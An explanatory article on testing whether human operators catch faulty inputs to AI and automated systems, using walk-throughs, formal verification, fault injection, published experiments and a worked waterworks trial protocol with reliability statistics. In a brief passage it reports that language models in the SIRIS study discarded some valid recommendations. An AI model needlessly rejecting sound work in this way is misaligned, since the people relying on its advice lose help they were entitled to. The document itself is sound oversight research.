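From December 2027 the AI Act will require deployers to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary authority, though deployers will remain free to organise their own staff. An operator who has to justify every rejected recommendation the next morning has less authority in practice than the written procedure grants. A manager can support the procedure by accepting false alarms without complaint and always letting the operator take the first safe step without permission.

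An inspector will find it much easier to confirm that the procedure exists than that it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that checklists and quality thresholds can show whether a system has adequate documentation, but that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily show whether human oversight is effective. A waterworks could pass a documentation check with a procedure that no operator has ever carried out.

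## How can operators' responses to suspect inputs be tested?

Tests of the waterworks' chlorine procedure can range from an hour spent going through a printed copy to trials in which the operator doesn't know that a reading is false. It makes sense to start with the cheaper tests, because they can reveal basic problems, such as an empty chlorine test kit, before anyone pays for a simulator session.

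### Walk-throughs and tabletop exercises

In a walk-through, an operator goes through each written step at the place where it would happen, without changing anything in the plant. This exposes practical problems, such as a tap behind a locked door or a pump screen whose password only the day shift knows. An observer with a stopwatch can also check whether 15 minutes is long enough for a hand test.

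A walk-through can also expose gaps in a procedure's logic. An operator who starts the chlorine procedure because a working analyser has read the same value for 30 minutes can't properly finish it, because the conditions for return require a technician to correct a fault that doesn't exist. The procedure needs simpler conditions for return after a false alarm, such as a hand test that agrees with the analyser and a reading that follows a small, deliberate dose change.

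In a tabletop exercise, everyone who would be involved sits in one room while a facilitator describes events and asks each person what they would do. It works well for finding confusion about who is responsible for what. For example, the operator may expect the duty manager to call the health authority, while the manager assumes the operator already has. It can also cover events that are too slow to simulate, such as a 12-hour analyser failure during a storm.

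Neither method measures whether operators would notice a false value on their own, and an announced drill doesn't either. A facilitator who reads out a chlorine value draws attention to it. Handing out printouts of the whole screen, with the false value among 20 others, reduces that problem.

### Checking the design with logic

Engineers can also check a design before anyone uses it. They write rules for the machine and the person in formal logic, and software searches for a sequence of events that obeys the rules but breaks a safety requirement.

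*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) examines how a pilot responds to a suspect input in an air taxi with a software copilot. The aircraft has three sources of position: satellite navigation, a laser scanner and an inertial unit. When tall buildings disturb the satellite signal, the copilot detects that satellite navigation disagrees with the other sources and tells the pilot that the sensor is unreliable. The pilot has the final say, so the copilot changes source only if the pilot agrees.

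Their model includes the pilot's reply as a formal requirement. Let M(t) mean that the copilot reports a sensor as unreliable at step t, and R(t) that the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" at step t. In simplified form:

R(t) ⇔ M(t − 1)

Bhattacharyya and colleagues use the rule that the pilot answers one step after every message and at no other time. They acknowledge that nobody can place requirements on a human as such, so they treat the rule as an expectation to validate with people in a simulator.

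Using that expectation, they proved nine properties of the human-machine team. One is that an unreliable sensor can stay in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor had just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

The work also exposed nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. The copilot missed the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" because another program was handling it. It also recommended switching to another sensor without checking that the other sensor was reliable. Either error could have made the response fail even if the pilot did everything right. A wrongly declared variable also made the checking software accept false properties, so the checks themselves needed testing. One simple test is to plant a known error and see whether the checker catches it.

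The study left late and missing replies to future work. That is a large omission, since a pilot with several alarms sounding may well not answer. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, addressed this by modelling the pilot's silence as a fault. Two requirements then failed: that the pilot replies, and the rule about unreliable sensors. For the sensor rule, the software produced a two-step counterexample in which the pilot said nothing and the aircraft kept using the bad sensor although a good one was available.

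In the new design, the copilot switches sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. The flight simulator tests used scripted pilot responses, so nobody has shown that five seconds is enough for a busy pilot to read the warning, check it and disagree. If that is too short, the copilot could act on a mistaken warning that the pilot was about to reject.

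A proof also depends on its definitions. In the 2021 model, a sensor counts as reliable if it reports a position close to that reported by at least one other sensor. If two sensors shared the same error, both would count as reliable and the correct one would not. All nine properties could still hold while the aircraft was in the wrong place. More generally, *Assured Autonomy* (2020) argues that facts assumed at design time change once a system is running, so design-stage checks are unlikely to be enough.

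### Injecting faults in a simulator

Fault injection puts false data into a running system on purpose. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots and other physical AI systems, describes each injection as:

y′ = ω(y, θ)

Here y is the true signal, y′ is the signal the system receives, ω is the kind of fault and θ is its settings. For a frozen chlorine analyser, ω is "hold one value" and θ gives the value and the starting time. If testers record θ and the simulator's random seed, they can repeat the trial with another operator. They should inject the fault at the sensor, which Boeing did not do in its MCAS tests.

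When a fault is injected also matters. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle in which the signal from an accelerator-pedal sensor was delayed. The vehicle tolerated the delay during the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds its engine speed deviated unacceptably from a fault-free run. A tester who tried only the first two minutes would have judged the fault harmless. Automated runs take little effort, so testers can try many faults and starting times without people, then use the dangerous ones in trials with operators.

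### Recent experiments

Some of the newest fault-injection work has no human operator. *OperAItor* (2026) puts a language-model agent in charge of a simulated chemical plant and gives the plant's controller a reactor pressure reading 1.2 bar below the true value. A separate safety system, which the agent cannot override, can intervene. A trial with human operators also needs a separate safety system that they cannot override.

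*SIRIS* (2026) also tests language models, but its design would suit tests of human operators. The models judged recommendations based on a flawed simulator of a computer system. Both problems in each pair had the same flaw, but it made the recommendation wrong in only one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol identified the flaw in nearly every response, so a test that scored only detection would have rated them almost perfect, but they still abandoned some valid recommendations. Telling models to inspect the simulator's code did not reliably improve their decisions, even when they identified the flaw more often.

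The largest of the recent trials with people took place in a simulated formaldehyde plant. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 participants, mostly chemical-engineering students, and analysed data from 87. Each participant dealt with three equipment failures. One group of 21 had AI support that detected the fault early and listed recovery steps, while another 21 had the same alarms and on-screen procedures without AI.

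In the two simpler scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster. In the third, which had a flood of alarms, the only significant difference was that this group acknowledged more alarms. With 21 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. But testing the AI support only on simple faults would not have shown that its benefit might shrink when operators were busiest.

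The AI's advice in that experiment was sound, whereas *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested wrong advice in medical emergencies. Its 35 participants each received nine correct recommendations and three deliberately wrong ones, a mix chosen to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. The errors concerned borderline treatments so that they would look realistic.

Those participants read written cases. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test of how physicians handle erroneous AI recommendations. The physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin patient, a data chart, an AI display and an experimenter playing the nurse. Members of the same group had earlier tracked physicians' eyes, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe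 explainable AI* (2024). Unlike a log of button presses, eye tracking can help distinguish an operator who never looked at the contradictory reading from one who looked and dismissed it.

None of these experiments tested how an AI system's regular operators respond during a normal shift when the system receives a false sensor reading. A deployer that wants this evidence will probably have to run that test itself.

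### A trial protocol

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing an AI system first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then in production. Their advice is about testing the system, but the same order suits trials with staff. False data should stay out of the live plant, because a false chlorine value could change the water people drink. Airports do test screeners by inserting fake weapons into live X-ray images, but the software can remove a fake image immediately.

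This protocol for the waterworks is an invented example. An operator spends four hours of an ordinary shift at a copy of the control system, disconnected from the pumps, while a colleague runs the real plant. A simple model calculates how the water responds to each dose. When the operator takes a hand test, an observer supplies the simulated result.

All operators take part, including night staff and contractors, because volunteers may be unusually confident. They know that some sessions contain faults, but not which ones or when. Managers agree not to use the results for discipline. Someone who does not score the sessions draws their order at random:

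| Sessions in every 20 | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All readings are sound | Normal work |
| 3 | The analyser is sound, but steady water keeps its reading flat for 30 minutes | Start the procedure, then trust the reading once the checks support it |
| 3 | The analyser freezes and no alarm sounds | Follow the procedure |
| 2 | The analyser drifts and no alarm sounds | Follow the procedure when the shift's routine hand test disagrees |
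| 2 | The analyser freezes while genuine alarms sound elsewhere | Fix the dose, then deal with the alarms by urgency |

The three sessions with a flat but sound reading serve the same purpose as the pairs in *SIRIS*. For half an hour the reading looks like that of a frozen analyser, so an operator who distrusts every flat reading will fail these sessions. Separating silent faults from false alarms also helps the scorers see which one caused a mistake. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) similarly separates them, comparing a perfect AI with one that misses people and one that also raises false alarms.

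Seven faulty sessions in 20 is far more than any plant would have in normal operation. Operators who expect faults will probably find more of them, so the results will overstate their performance on the live system. Using fewer faults would be more realistic, but the test would need more sessions to produce useful results.

### What to measure

The pass marks here are illustrative too:

| Measure | How to score it | Pass mark |
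|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first false value until the operator says "chlorine reading suspect" | 35 minutes for a frozen reading |
| Correct choice of source | Whether the operator tests water from the main pipe and acts on the result | Every faulty session |
| Time to fallback | From the first false value until the pump is at the last confirmed dose | 40 minutes for a frozen reading |
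| Needless rejection | Sound readings discarded after the checks supported them | At most one in the 13 sound sessions |
| Safe return | Whether the operator met every condition before using the model again | Every return |

Timing has to start at the first false value because a silent fault triggers no alarm. The procedure's return to normal takes more than six hours, so the observer can test the return separately by moving the simulated clock forward.

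Pass marks should be based on how long operators have to act before harm occurs. In their two simpler scenarios, Amazu and colleagues ranked participants against one another and counted anyone slower than the median as "poor". That is useful for comparing groups, but about half the participants would be rated "poor" whether everyone had acted in time or everyone had been too slow.

An operator who never notices the fault has no detection time. The plant should count the missed fault as a failure, because leaving that operator out would improve the average. Amazu and colleagues replaced six missing accuracy scores with zeros, even though a zero on their squared-error scale means a perfect setting.

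Tests should score needless rejection separately because a change can improve one kind of decision and worsen another. When physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues thought a citation supported the AI's answer, they resisted wrong advice less but adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise). A trial that included only correct advice would have shown only the benefit of the citations.

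### How many trials are enough?

A run of successes proves less than most people expect. If operators mishandle a fault with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Operators who fail almost one time in ten could still succeed 30 times in a row.

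| Faulty trials without a failure | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing 99% reliability, the level that Boeing calculated for unreliable airspeed, therefore takes 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to 473. Good operators can also fail this test. A team that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials, and even a team that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance.

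Only faulty sessions count towards these totals. If seven in every 20 sessions are faulty, the waterworks would need about 850 sessions, or 3,400 hours of operators' time. If eight operators each did one session a month, that would take almost nine years, and by then the staff, the analyser and the model would probably have changed.

The trials of a small team are not independent either. An operator who misunderstands the procedure may fail every time, and one who has seen a frozen reading in March will look for it in April. A rough correction for m trials per person, with a correlation of ρ between one person's results, is:

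effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If six operators do five trials each and ρ is 0.5, their 30 trials provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Even if no trial fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. The plant also has to assume a value for ρ in that case, because it can't be estimated from results with no failures.

Small trials are still good at finding common problems. In seven faulty sessions, a mistake that spoils one response in three has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, while a mistake that spoils one in 100 has a 7% chance. A small team should therefore use its trials to find and fix weaknesses, and not report a clean record as proof of high reliability.

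A plant can also set its target by how often the fault occurs. Suppose the analyser freezes about once every five years, and the plant can accept one mishandled freeze in a century. Operators then have to succeed 95% of the time, and demonstrating this takes 59 trials without a failure. For a rare fault with severe consequences, the required number of trials may be impractical, and an automatic limit on the dose protects better than more trials.

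Two other approaches make better use of a small number of trials. Plants with the same equipment and procedure can pool their results, so 30 plants would need only about ten trials with a fault each, although operators at one plant may share bad habits. Recording how long operators take also gives more information than recording only whether they pass. Suppose the water takes four hours to become unsafe. Three operators who fix the dose after 31, 33 and 36 minutes all have a wide margin. Times of 60, 150 and 230 minutes would also be three passes, but the slowest operator would have had only ten minutes left.

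### When to test again

Test results apply only to the system and staff tested. After a model update, the plant can replay its library of faults through the new version without operators and compare its recommendations with the old version's. If the advice, the screen or the length of the model's memory has changed, the plant also needs to run new trials with operators. A new analyser may hold a steady reading for longer than the old one, so the plant has to measure that time before keeping the 30-minute rule.

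Staffing changes are easier to overlook than equipment changes. A response that two people managed comfortably may be too much for one, so cutting the night shift to a single operator should trigger a retest. New staff should complete a test session with simulated faults before they work alone.

Some systems change without an update. Ganeriwala and colleagues' copilot learns from the pilot's replies, so each time a pilot rejects a warning about a medium-sized error, a similar warning becomes less likely. A pilot who wrongly dismissed several true warnings could train the copilot to stop giving them. Systems like this need retesting on a schedule, with the settings they have learned during operation.

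Near misses are the most realistic tests of operators' responses because nobody plans them. Reports will miss some, since operators can't report a frozen reading they never noticed. Amazu and colleagues point out that plants already store operators' manual interventions in their data logs but rarely analyse them. The waterworks could search its logs each month for long runs of identical chlorine values and compare them with the hand tests and dose changes made at the time.

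The plant should count each genuine fault found this way, whether or not the operator caught it, and use it as a scenario in the next round of sessions. The warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, so the plant should also send an account of each fault to the vendor and to other sites that use the same model.
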